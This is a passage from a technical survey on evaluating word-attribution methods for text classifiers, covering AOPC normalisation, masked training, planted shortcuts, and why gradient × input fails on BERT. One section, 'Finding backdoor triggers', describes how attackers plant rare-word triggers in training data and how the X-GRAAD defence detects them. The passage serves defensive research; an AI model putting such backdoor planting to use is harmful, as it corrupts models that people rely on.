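Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) showed in *Normalized AOPC* that comparing AOPC scores between models can lead to wrong conclusions, even when every explanation is perfect. They found eleven studies that made such comparisons. For example, to test whether a new training method makes a classifier easier to explain, researchers might compute AOPC for the old and new models and prefer the one with the higher score.

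A simple example uses two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both models output 1, and the weights are the correct importance scores. Removing the inputs one by one, from most to least important, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0. The average of these drops, called the AOPC, is 0.75. For the second model the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and the AOPC is 0.90. The second model has a higher AOPC only because it relies on fewer inputs.

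The way a model combines its inputs also affects its AOPC. Edin and colleagues built one model that needs either input of a pair and another that needs both. The "either" model has an AOPC of 0.6 with the best possible ranking, while the "both" model has at least 0.65 even with the worst.

Their solution is to rescale each score by the limits for that model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

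The result is 0 for the worst ranking and 1 for the best. Finding the exact limits means trying every order of the words, and 12 words have about 479 million orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues used beam search, which builds the orders word by word and keeps only the most promising ones at each step. Keeping five was enough for most of their datasets, but a collection of news articles required 1,000.

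Real models differed almost as much as the invented ones. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.8 for one BERT model and about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model (RoBERTa is a variant of BERT trained differently). An AOPC of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

Normalisation often changed which models looked most faithful. For sufficiency on SST-2, the rank correlation between the original and normalised orders of the models was 0.43, where 1 means an identical order. The order of explanation methods within a model changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92. Every method applied to the same model and text has the same limits, so normalisation can change the order of the methods only when researchers average over texts with different limits.

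Ordinary AOPC can therefore still be used to compare methods on a single model, such as the gradient norm and integrated gradients. But normalisation doesn't solve the problem that texts with missing words are strange, because its limits also come from the model's outputs on such texts.

### Training a model to accept masked words

Another response is to train the model on masked texts too. Hase and colleagues added a heavily masked copy of every training text, with the same label. This made the models much more robust to missing words but reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets.

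Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of masking. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on batches in which half the texts were intact and each of the others had a random share of its tokens masked, from none to all. Performance on intact texts did not fall on average across 16 datasets.

They then checked whether the models could handle masked text. When every word is masked, a classifier can use little besides the length of the text, so it should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this, while models trained on masked texts reached this level. They also used a statistical test to compare the models' internal vectors for masked test texts with those for similarly masked validation texts. Only the models trained with masking consistently showed no sign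 that the input was unfamiliar, although such a test cannot prove that an input is familiar.

To rank the explanation methods, Madsen and colleagues masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until every token was masked. Recomputing matters because a model that loses one cue may use another that carries the same information. The results below show how many percentage points performance fell below its level with random masking, averaged over all amounts of masking. The dataset bAbI-2 consists of artificial stories with questions.

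| Method | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient, L1 norm | 12.1 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, absolute value | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute value | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute value | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |

Leave-one-out masks each token in turn and uses the change in output as that token's score. It did best on SST-2, but the test also masks tokens, which gives this method an advantage, so the comparison among the gradient methods is more informative. On SST-2, gradient norms performed about as well as the absolute values of integrated gradients and clearly better than the absolute values of gradient × input. On bAbI-2, the unsigned methods hardly differed, probably because the answer depends on a few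 words that they all identify.

Signed and unsigned scores are not directly comparable in this test. A signed method can mask the words that support the correct label and leave the words that oppose it, which may push the model towards the wrong answer. An unsigned method can't do this, which explains how integrated gradients can score 31.8 with signs and 13.7 without them.

Although signed gradient × input has the advantage of a sign, masking its highest-scoring words on SST-2 did less damage than masking words at random. The same happened with the smaller RoBERTa model on at least six of the other datasets, including BoolQ and the longer film reviews of IMDB.

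Madsen and colleagues compute the norms in this experiment differently from the gradient norm defined earlier. They represent each token by a vector with one entry per vocabulary word and take the gradient with respect to that vector. By the chain rule, each entry of this gradient is the dot product of the usual embedding gradient with one word's embedding. Their norm combines all these dot products, so it gives more weight to directions in which the vocabulary's embeddings are large. Gradient × input is unchanged, because it uses only the token's own entry, which is the usual dot product g · e.

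The results also may not apply to ordinary classifiers. On SST-2, the L2 norm reached 40% of the best score possible for an unsigned method, compared with 26% in the earlier retraining test. Madsen and colleagues warn that the two tests are not fully comparable, but they suspect that masked training makes gradients more faithful. They could not check this by running their test on ordinary models, because masked texts would be unlike the texts those models were trained to classify.

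*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness so that explanations based on masking are valid only if the model saw masked contexts in training. Most erasure tests on ordinary classifiers would fail this requirement. For generative models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes correcting erasure tests for how much information each method's scores remove.

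### Agreement with human highlights

Researchers can also ask people to mark the words they think justify a label, then compare those words with a model's word scores. The ERASER datasets include such marked words. DeYoung and colleagues rank the words by score and measure agreement by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the marked words are nearer the top of the ranking and equals 1 when they all come first.

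Their film-review results show why this is a poor test of faithfulness. All the scores explain the same model, which classified the reviews very well.

| Word scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

Excluding the random scores, the two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness has flaws, and it favours LIME, which also removes words. But unlike the human highlights, which would be the same for any model, it depends on what the model does with the text.

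Agreement with people therefore measures plausibility. Harbecke gives the example of a classifier that makes a mistake, where a correct explanation may point to words that no expert would choose. The comparison would penalise that explanation, and also one that revealed a shortcut the annotators had not noticed. Better annotators would not solve this. The two annotators of the film reviews agreed well with each other, but that shows only that people read the reviews in similar ways.

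### Planting the answer

For a network trained on realistic text, the best way to know which words should score highest is to plant a shortcut in the data, meaning words that predict the label. Lyu and colleagues describe a version in which researchers assign labels to real reviews at random, so that nothing in the text predicts them. They then change every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in reviews with the other. A classifier that does better than chance on new reviews prepared in the same way must be using the articles, so a faithful method should give them the highest scores. Bastings and colleagues also test word scores with planted shortcuts.

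This test needs no human judgement about which words look important, and it doesn't remove any words. But the planted cue may be easier to find than a natural one. The articles predict the label perfectly and nothing else in the review helps, while a natural shortcut may be spread over several words, work only some of the time and compete with real evidence. A method that misses the planted cue has clearly failed, but one that finds it could still miss a subtler cue in an ordinary classifier.

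## When does the gradient norm find the words a model relied on?

Bastings and colleagues tested this by planting shortcuts in three datasets and checking which tokens received the highest scores. For BERT, the L1 and L2 norms almost always put the planted tokens first. For an LSTM, they often found only one token of a two-token shortcut. The signed mean did badly for BERT in every case.

### Planting the shortcuts

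The shortcuts consist of tokens that do not occur in the original data. In examples that Bastings and colleagues published, the tokens are "zeroa" and "onea". There are three kinds of shortcut:

- **Single token:** a text with "zeroa" has label 0, and a text with "onea" has label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same rule applies, but only if another special token also appears in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and the one that comes first gives the label.

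The two-token versions imitate real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review. The digit 3 alone is not a rating, and the same words in another order would not be one either.

Each planted example was a real text with the tokens inserted at random positions and the label set by the rule. The tokens of a two-token shortcut were at most 50 tokens apart. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, some ordinary texts also had one of the tokens inserted but kept their original labels, so that one token alone would not reliably predict the label.

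The datasets were SST-2, IMDB, which has longer reviews, and Toxicity, a collection of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic. A single toxic phrase makes a comment toxic, whereas a review's label depends on its overall sentiment. Combining the three datasets with three shortcuts gave nine settings, each with its own BERT and its own LSTM.

A planted shortcut can serve as the right answer only if the model uses it, so Bastings and colleagues checked whether their models did. On new texts that all contained the shortcut, BERT was right at least 99.7% of the time and the LSTM at least 99.8%. Models trained on the original data were right on 50% of the same texts, no better than guessing, so nothing but the shortcut could have revealed the label. The models trained with the shortcut lost no more than 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary test texts, so they had also learned the real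 task.

In a further experiment, the planted label always contradicted the text's original label, so a model that followed the shortcut had to override everything else in the text. The results were very similar.

### Precision and rank

The main measure is precision@k, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

precision@k = (shortcut tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens) / k

The result for a dataset is the average over its texts. For a single-token shortcut, this average is the share of texts in which the shortcut token scores highest.

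Mean rank measures how far down the ranking one must go to find every shortcut token. The best value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair. Suppose a method ranks one token of a pair first and the other ninth. The rank is 9, and precision is 0.5 because only one of the top two tokens belongs to the shortcut. If the other token were 200th, precision would still be 0.5, but a developer would be much less likely to notice that token.

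The table gives the precision for gradients of the logit.

| Dataset and shortcut | BERT, L2 norm | BERT, signed mean | LSTM, L2 norm | LSTM, signed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
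| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

### Norms on BERT

The L2 norm had a precision of 0.99 or more in seven of the nine settings, and the L1 norm had the same results. The lowest precision, 0.87, was for a two-token shortcut in the long IMDB reviews. The mean rank there was still 2 after rounding, so a shortcut token that missed the top two usually ranked just below them.

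LIME was the strongest competitor. It used 3,000 randomly altered copies of each text, whereas the norm needs only one backward pass. LIME matched the norm on single tokens but did much worse in all six two-token settings, where its precision was between 0.58 and 0.88. Gradient × input and integrated gradients also did much worse than the norm on BERT.

### Why the signed mean comes first or last

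For BERT, the signed mean had a precision between 0.34 and 0.46 across the logit and probability versions. This is far better than chance, since a random ranking would put a given token first in about 5% of 20-token sentences. But its mean rank was no better than chance. On SST-2, the single shortcut token had a mean rank of 12, while a random ranking would put it about tenth or eleventh on average.

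The shortcut token could rank first in 41% of sentences and still have the reported mean rank of 12 only if it often ranked near the bottom in the rest. For example, if it came first in 41% of 20-token sentences and last in the other 59%, its mean rank would be 0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 20 ≈ 12. The signed mean apparently gave the token a score with a large magnitude but an unreliable sign.

Rounding error would explain this. If the gradient is taken before BERT's first normalisation step, its signed mean is only rounding error, which is larger when the slopes are larger. The shortcut token has the largest slopes, so its error would tend to be the largest, but the sign would be arbitrary.

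The results for the logit and the probability also support this explanation. With a sigmoid, switching from one to the other should leave the ranking of words unchanged. The precision of the norms stayed the same for both networks, as did the precision of the signed mean for the LSTM. But the precision of BERT's signed mean changed, for example from 0.38 to 0.34 for the token in context on IMDB. Rounding errors can change with the switch, while a real difference between words should not. Bastings and colleagues do not discuss the cause. Repeating the calculation with higher numerical precision would test this explanation directly.

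### Norms on the LSTM

The LSTM results depended much more on the shortcut. With a single token, the L2 norm had a precision of 0.95 on SST-2 and 1.00 on IMDB. With two tokens, its precision fell to between 0.50 and 0.56 on all three datasets. A precision of 0.5 usually means that only one of the two tokens was in the top two. The other could be much lower in the ranking. The mean rank was 11 for the token in context on SST-2 and 50 for the ordered pair on IMDB.

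The single token on Toxicity was an exception. The signed mean ranked it first in 59% of comments, compared with 37% for the L2 norm and 29% for the L1 norm. But the signed mean sometimes ranked the token far down the list, so its mean rank was 6. The norms usually ranked it just below the top, for a mean rank of 2. A developer who reads the top three words of each comment might still prefer a norm.

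Precision on two-token shortcuts could be low partly because the LSTM learned to rely on only one of the tokens. Every text in the planted test set contains both tokens, so a model that used only "zeroa" and "onea" would pass both accuracy checks. In that case, a score that highlighted one token would be correct. The ordinary texts with a lone token should have discouraged the LSTM from relying on one token, but neither check measured whether they did. On SST-2, gradient × input often found both tokens in the same LSTMs, which suggests that the second token did matter there.

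Bastings and colleagues guess that the norm works better on BERT because of its residual connections. Each layer of BERT adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it. The gradient therefore has a direct path back to the embeddings, which may make it less noisy. They did not test this, and BERT also differs from the LSTM in depth and pretraining.

### How far the result reaches

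Each figure comes from a single run with one trained model, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with another random start. All the tasks are two-class classification of English texts, and BERT and the LSTM are now old models.

The planted tokens are also unusual. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok study how attribution methods favor certain words and positions. Placing the tokens at random protects the test against a method that favors, say, the start of a text, but not against one that favors unfamiliar tokens. Favoring unfamiliar tokens would raise a method's precision for the wrong reason. The norm's failures on the LSTM make it less likely that the norm favors such tokens in general, but it could still do so on BERT. Planting a rule made from ordinary words would help to settle this, as long as the original data contained no counterexamples.

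### When the aggregation rule decides the verdict

Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, tested whether attribution methods help people find misleading patterns in training data. They considered the gradient norm unsuitable because it has no sign, so they used the signed mean for both plain and integrated gradients. In one experiment, they planted single-token shortcuts in SST-2, and their methods ranked the planted token first only 12–13% of the time.

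Gradients can reveal simple shortcuts. On the same dataset, with the same kind of shortcut, the norm of BERT's gradient ranked the shortcut token first 99% of the time. Bastings and colleagues therefore attribute the poor result to the signed mean. This is probably only part of the explanation. The signed mean of the plain gradient reached 41–43% in their own experiment, so some other difference between the two experiments must account for the rest.

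### Tests that require a sign

Several other studies compared aggregation rules, and some recommend against the norm. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) tested five kinds of network, none of them a transformer. Four were recurrent networks or close relatives, including an LSTM, and the fifth was a convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words.

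In their first experiment, they shuffled sentences from different documents, joined them ten at a time and had the network classify each result. A method succeeded if its highest-scoring word came from a document of the predicted class. They used Yelp reviews, labelled positive or negative, and newsgroup posts on 20 topics. The figures below show how often the gradient of the logit succeeded.

| Method | Yelp, all five networks | Newsgroups, recurrent networks | Newsgroups, convolutional network |
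|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 0.61–0.70 | 0.25–0.47 | 0.79 |
| Gradient × input | 0.77–0.88 | 0.59–0.79 | 0.89 |
| Random word | 0.66–0.70 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.21 |

On Yelp, the norm did no better than picking a word at random. Poerner and colleagues attribute its poor results to the fact that it cannot tell evidence for a class from evidence against it. If the prediction for a mixed text is "positive", choosing "disgusting" counts as a failure, even if the network relied on that word heavily. The Yelp result is therefore weak evidence that the norm picks words the network ignored.

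The missing sign can't fully explain the newsgroup results, though. The norm had no sign for the convolutional network either, yet it succeeded 79% of the time there, compared with 25% for the LSTM, which is barely above chance. This agrees with the results for planted shortcuts, where the norm also did poorly with an LSTM.

The second experiment used networks that predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. In "the children with the telescope are home", the correct form depends on the subject, "children", so a method succeeded if it gave the subject the highest score. Among sentences where the network predicted the right form, the L2 norm succeeded in 19–63%, depending on the network, and gradient × input in 56–81%. Always choosing the word just before the verb would have succeeded about 66% of the time.

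Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, extended this approach to larger models that predict the next word. They tested an LSTM, a QRNN (a hybrid of recurrent and convolutional networks) and a transformer. Before computing the scores, they replaced each model's last layer with one that predicts only whether the next verb is singular or plural, or whether the next pronoun is masculine or feminine. This removed other reasons for predicting a particular word.

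They then compared the scores of nouns that agree with the correct answer and nouns that do not. If the model was right, an agreeing noun should have the highest score, and if the model was wrong, a disagreeing noun should. In "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the next verb should be plural, so "companies" should score higher than "U.S." and "Europe" if the model was right. The table shows the share of examples that passed this test on two of the four datasets. Penn Treebank tests verbs in news articles, and Winobias tests pronouns in artificial sentences.

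| Model and dataset | Gradient × input | L2 norm | Gradient × input, SmoothGrad | L2 norm, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 0.452 | 0.683 | 0.780 | 0.543 |
| LSTM, Winobias | 0.403 | 0.680 | 0.984 | 0.625 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 0.551 | 0.604 | 0.842 | 0.592 |
| Transformer, Winobias | 0.781 | 0.481 | 0.994 | 0.437 |

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the embeddings, computes the gradient, and averages the result over several noisy copies (30 in this case). It greatly improved gradient × input but did not help the gradient norm.

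Ding and Koehn say in a footnote that the norm performed "much worse" than gradient × input, and left it out of their main results. Their own figures do not support this for the plain gradient, where the norm was ahead in eight of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, including all four for the LSTM. They describe the two rules as about equal in their appendix. The norm was clearly worse only with SmoothGrad. They also object to the norm in principle because it cannot give negative scores, and they think nouns like "Europe" should have large negative ones. Their test therefore measures contribution rather than sensitivity, as does that of Poerner and colleagues.

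### Known words in hospital notes

In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2020) scored words as a first step towards explaining LSTMs with rules. To choose how to combine the gradient dimensions, they built documents from sentences in hospital notes and labelled them by a simplified test for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A document was "septic" if it mentioned an infection and at least two of six signs of inflammation, and "non-septic" otherwise. Negated mentions such as "no signs of infection" did not count.

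For each document, Sushil and colleagues counted the medical terms in the rule and the words that negated them as the correct answer. They then took the same number of words with the largest absolute scores and measured the overlap. For an LSTM with 100-dimensional embeddings and 50 hidden units, the overlap was 50.2% for gradient × input, 38.2% for the L2 norm and 33.5% for the signed sum. Gradient × input also had the highest overlap for the other LSTMs they tried.

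In this comparison, a large negative score counted as much as a large positive one, which may be why the signed sum came so close to the norm. The right answer is less certain here than with the planted shortcuts. A document that says there is no infection is "non-septic" whatever signs of inflammation it mentions, yet the expected set still includes all of those signs. A faithful score could rank those terms low and lose points for it. The classifiers were also only 92–96% accurate, so they had not learned the rule perfectly.

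### Human highlights, masking and translations

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared explanation methods on five properties instead of checking them against one kind of right answer. It used a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on three datasets: film reviews, tweets, and sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first. It found that gradient-based explanations did best overall.

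One property was agreement with words that people had marked. In the tweets, people marked about 10 of 20.5 words on average, so a randomly chosen word would be correct about half the time. Faithfulness was measured by masking the highest-scoring words in steps of 10% and recording how much performance fell. Two other properties concerned consistency, which is whether a method gives similar scores when two models, or two texts, produce similar activity inside the network.

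The last property was whether the scores indicate the model's confidence. Atanasova and colleagues expect a confident model to have large positive scores for the predicted class and large negative scores for the others. A norm cannot follow this pattern because it is never negative. An overall ranking therefore mixes properties that depend on sign with properties that do not, and a developer checking a model for shortcuts may not need all five.

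Zaman and Belinkov compared the L2 norm and the mean by correlating the scores for English sentences with the scores for their translations, then repeated the comparison with other tests. The values for the signed mean of the plain gradient come from their results for guided backpropagation. The last column measures agreement with human highlights on English sentence pairs.

| Scores | Correlation across translations | Comprehensiveness | Agreement with people |
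|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.566 | 0.316 | 0.653 |
| Gradient, mean of absolute slopes | 0.568 | 0.308 | 0.653 |
| Gradient, signed mean | 0.003 | 0.285 | 0.413 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.610 | 0.310 | 0.633 |
| Integrated gradients, signed mean | 0.188 | 0.304 | 0.473 |

The signed mean scored below the norm in every comparison, but the margin depended on the test. Its comprehensiveness was only slightly lower, while its correlation across translations was almost zero. Zaman and Belinkov argue that erasure tests are so noisy that they barely distinguish the methods. Across all the methods they tried, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 in the translation test but only 0.01 for comprehensiveness.

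The test separates the methods clearly, but a method can do well in it by giving high scores to the same words in every language, whether or not the classifier relied on them. The highest correlation across translations, 0.720, came from multiplying each slope by its embedding coordinate and taking the L2 norm of the products. The L2 norm of a layer's activations came second, at 0.697, even though it uses no gradient and does not depend on which output one wants to explain.

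### Why the recommendations differ

The studies used different networks and different definitions of a right answer, and this accounts for much of the disagreement.

| Study | Networks | Right answer | Result for the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastings and colleagues | BERT, LSTM | Planted tokens | Best for BERT, unreliable for the LSTM |
| Poerner and colleagues | Recurrent and convolutional | A word that supports the prediction | Worse than gradient × input |
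| Ding and Koehn | LSTM, QRNN, transformer | A noun that supports the prediction | Mixed for plain gradients, worse with SmoothGrad |
| Sushil and colleagues | LSTM | Words used to set the label | Worse than gradient × input |
| Zaman and Belinkov | Multilingual relatives of BERT | Matching words in translations | Better than the signed mean |

The tests of Poerner and colleagues and of Ding and Koehn penalise a score that highlights evidence against the prediction. The texts with planted shortcuts contain no competing shortcut for the other class, so an unsigned score loses little there. The planted test is closer to the task of a developer who wants to know which words the model reacts to, but the sign matters when explaining why the model chose "positive" despite some negative words.

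The norm's performance also varies with the network. Its worst results come mainly from LSTMs and other recurrent networks, and its best come from BERT. Only Bastings and colleagues compared the norm with gradient × input on BERT using words that the model had demonstrably learned to use. Sushil and colleagues advise using gradient × input for LSTMs, and it also did better than the norm on most of the LSTMs that Bastings and colleagues tested.

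Some recommendations differ only because "mean" can refer to the average of the signed slopes or the average of their absolute values. Someone who reads that the "mean" works well, where it refers to absolute values, could average the signed slopes and end up with the rule that failed on the planted shortcuts.

### Finding backdoor triggers

A backdoor is a shortcut that an attacker plants in a model. The attacker adds a rare word, the trigger, to some training texts and gives them all the same label. The trained model then predicts that label whenever a text contains the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. *Unmasking Backdoors* (Das, Chen and Bhuyan, 2025) uses the gradient norm to find the trigger when the model is already in use.

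The X-GRAAD defence computes two scores for each token. The gradient score is the L2 norm of the token's gradient for the predicted class's logit, divided by the average norm in the text. The attention score is the attention the token receives from all tokens, averaged over every layer and head, minus the average for the text. X-GRAAD multiplies the two scores to get the token's suspicion score, and the highest suspicion score in a text becomes the score for the whole text.

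If a text scores above a threshold, the defence changes one or two characters in each of the text's most suspicious tokens and runs the model again. For BERT, the threshold is the score that 95% of clean validation texts fall below. A trigger such as "cf" no longer works once misspelled, while most ordinary texts remain understandable with a misspelled word.

Das and colleagues tested three attacks on three datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data didn't stop the attacks, which still succeeded against BERT 82% to 100% of the time. With X-GRAAD, the success rate for BERT was 0.0% in all nine combinations of attack and dataset, and accuracy on clean texts stayed between 91% and 95%. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the highest success rate with X-GRAAD was 9%.

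ALBERT, another relative of BERT, was harder to protect. Das and colleagues lowered its threshold so far that about 35% of clean texts would be flagged. One attack on SST-2 still succeeded 20% of the time, and accuracy on clean texts was only 81.5% in that case.

The defence works only if it damages the right word, so the results for BERT suggest that the combined score nearly always found the trigger. Both the gradient norm and the attention score contributed to this. When Das and colleagues tried them separately on a collection of news articles, each let more attacks through than the combination did. The triggers were also short, rare words, much like the single planted tokens on which the norm of BERT's gradient had already done well.

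## Why does multiplying the gradient by the embedding fail on BERT?

Bastings and colleagues found that gradient × input identified the planted shortcuts much better for LSTMs than for BERT. With a single-token shortcut, its precision was 1.00 for the LSTM on all three datasets, but only 0.29 to 0.59 for BERT. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave BERT identical figures. The table shows the results for explanations of the logit.

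| Dataset and shortcut | LSTM, gradient × input | LSTM, integrated from zero | BERT, gradient × input | BERT, integrated from zero | BERT, integrated from mask token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| IMDB, single token | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
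| IMDB, token in context | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Toxicity, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Bastings and colleagues point out the match on BERT but do not explain it. The likely cause is layer normalization, the first operation BERT applies to its embeddings.

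### Layer normalisation

For each token, BERT adds up three vectors: the word embedding w, a vector p for the token's position, and a vector q for its segment, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two texts. It then applies layer normalisation to the sum s = w + p + q:

LN(s)_j = γ_j (s_j − m) / √(v + ε) + β_j

Here m and v are the mean and variance of the coordinates of s, γ_j and β_j are learned constants, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

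Doubling every coordinate of s doubles both s_j − m and √v, so their ratio stays the same. *Layer Normalization* (2016), which proposed the method, notes that rescaling a single input does not change the model's prediction. The term ε makes this slightly inexact. A lemma in *Power law graph attention* (2026) shows that multiplying the input by c has the same effect as dividing ε by c². This hardly matters unless s is very close to zero.

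### Why the word's score cancels

Everything BERT does with a token's embedding comes after this normalisation. Multiplying s by a positive number α therefore leaves the output unchanged:

f(αs) = f(s)

Since the output stays the same as α varies, its slope with respect to α is zero. By the chain rule, that slope at α = 1 is ∇f · s, so

∇f · s = 0

A small change to w changes s by the same amount, and so does a small change to p or q. All three vectors therefore have the same gradient, and the equation splits into

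∇f · w = −∇f · (p + q)

The word's gradient × input score is just the score of its position and segment with the sign reversed.

An invented four-dimensional example shows how misleading this can be. Let the logit be four times the first coordinate of the normalised vector, with γ = 1, β = 0 and a negligible ε. Suppose w = (2, 3, −1, 0) and p + q = (0, −1, 1, 0), so s = (2, 2, 0, 0). The mean and variance are both 1, the normalised vector is (1, 1, −1, −1), and the logit is 4. The gradient is (2, −2, 0, 0), which gives the word a score of −2 and its position and segment a combined score of 2.

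So gradient × input predicts that setting the word's embedding to zero would raise the logit by 2. The logit would actually fall from 4 to 0, because the first coordinate of the normalised p + q is zero.

If we now make p + q ten times smaller and change w to (2, 2.1, −0.1, 0), s stays the same, so the logit and the gradient don't change. Setting w to zero still lowers the logit to 0, because normalisation removes the length of p + q. But the word's score is now −0.2 instead of −2. The score therefore depends on how s is split between w and p + q, even when the split changes neither the prediction nor the effect of removing the word.

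### Integrating from zero

Differentiating both sides of f(αs) = f(s) with respect to s gives α∇f(αs) = ∇f(s), or

∇f(αs) = ∇f(s) / α

Halving s doubles the gradient but leaves its direction unchanged. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives the same inverse relation between the gradient of layer normalisation and the length of its input.

With a zero baseline and 100 equal steps, integrated gradients average the gradients computed with every token's vector scaled by α = 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Each gradient is a multiple of the original, and their average is about 5.19 times the original for every token. The word's score changes from −2 to −10.4, but every score grows by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. With 1,000 steps, the factor is about 7.49. The unchanged ranking would explain why integrated gradients did no better than gradient × input on BERT, and why going from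 100 to 1,000 steps didn't help.

The scores also fail to add up to the difference in output, because nearly all of that difference arises very close to zero, where ε is no longer negligible. If the variance is 1 and ε is 10⁻¹², this happens around α = 0.000001, but a calculation with 1,000 steps has its first point at 0.001. In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove a general version for layer normalisation by itself, in which gradient × input and integrated gradients from zero with a fixed number of steps both approach zero as ε does. Users can detect the problem by checking whether the scores add up to the difference in output.

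The link between this derivation and the BERT results is an inference. The derivation assumes that the path shrinks the full sum s. If only w shrinks while p and q stay fixed, s changes direction along the path, and the two methods can rank words differently. Bastings and colleagues define the input as the token embedding without saying whether it includes the position and segment embeddings. If they also multiplied the gradient by the full sum s, every score should be zero, and the ranking would come only from ε and rounding error.

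The LSTM results fit the explanation. A standard LSTM does not normalise its embeddings, and the two methods give different results on it. For example, their precision for the token in context on IMDB is 0.35 and 0.67. The mask baseline results also fit, because moving from the mask token's embedding to the word's embedding changes the direction of s, so the cancellation does not apply. With this baseline, precision on BERT improved in seven settings and stayed the same in two.

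But cancellation cannot be the whole problem. A baseline of padding tokens also avoids it, yet precision with that baseline was lower than with the zero baseline in six of the nine settings. Even with the mask token as the baseline, integrated gradients matched the gradient norm in only one setting, the single token on IMDB.

### Before or after the normalisation

The cancellation depends on where the software takes the gradient. In the example, the gradient with respect to the normalised vector is (4, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with that vector is 4, the whole logit, so nothing cancels. But this score covers the word, its position and its segment together. Two papers can therefore use the label "gradient × input on BERT" for quite different scores.

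Taking the gradient later does not avoid the problem entirely, because BERT normalises again after every attention and feed-forward step. Models such as GPT-2 and Llama instead normalise a copy of each vector before each step, while the original continues along a residual path. Rescaling an embedding then changes its size relative to what the layers add, which can change the output. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) identifies this residual path as one reason full transformers are not exactly scale-invariant. The exact equation ∇f · s = 0 therefore does not carry over to the embeddings of models like GPT-2 and Llama.

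### Treating the scale as a constant

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, studied the loss at every layer. They start from the principle of conservation, which says that the scores of a layer's inputs should add up to the same total as the scores of its outputs. For layer normalisation, they prove that gradient × input gives

total before = (1 − v / (v + ε)) × total after

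With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only about a millionth of the total gets through.

Attention also breaks conservation, because the attention weights depend on the token vectors. Gradient × input counts both the information a token contributes and its influence on the weights. Ali and colleagues show that the total can then be too high or too low, so some heads count too much in the explanation and others too little.

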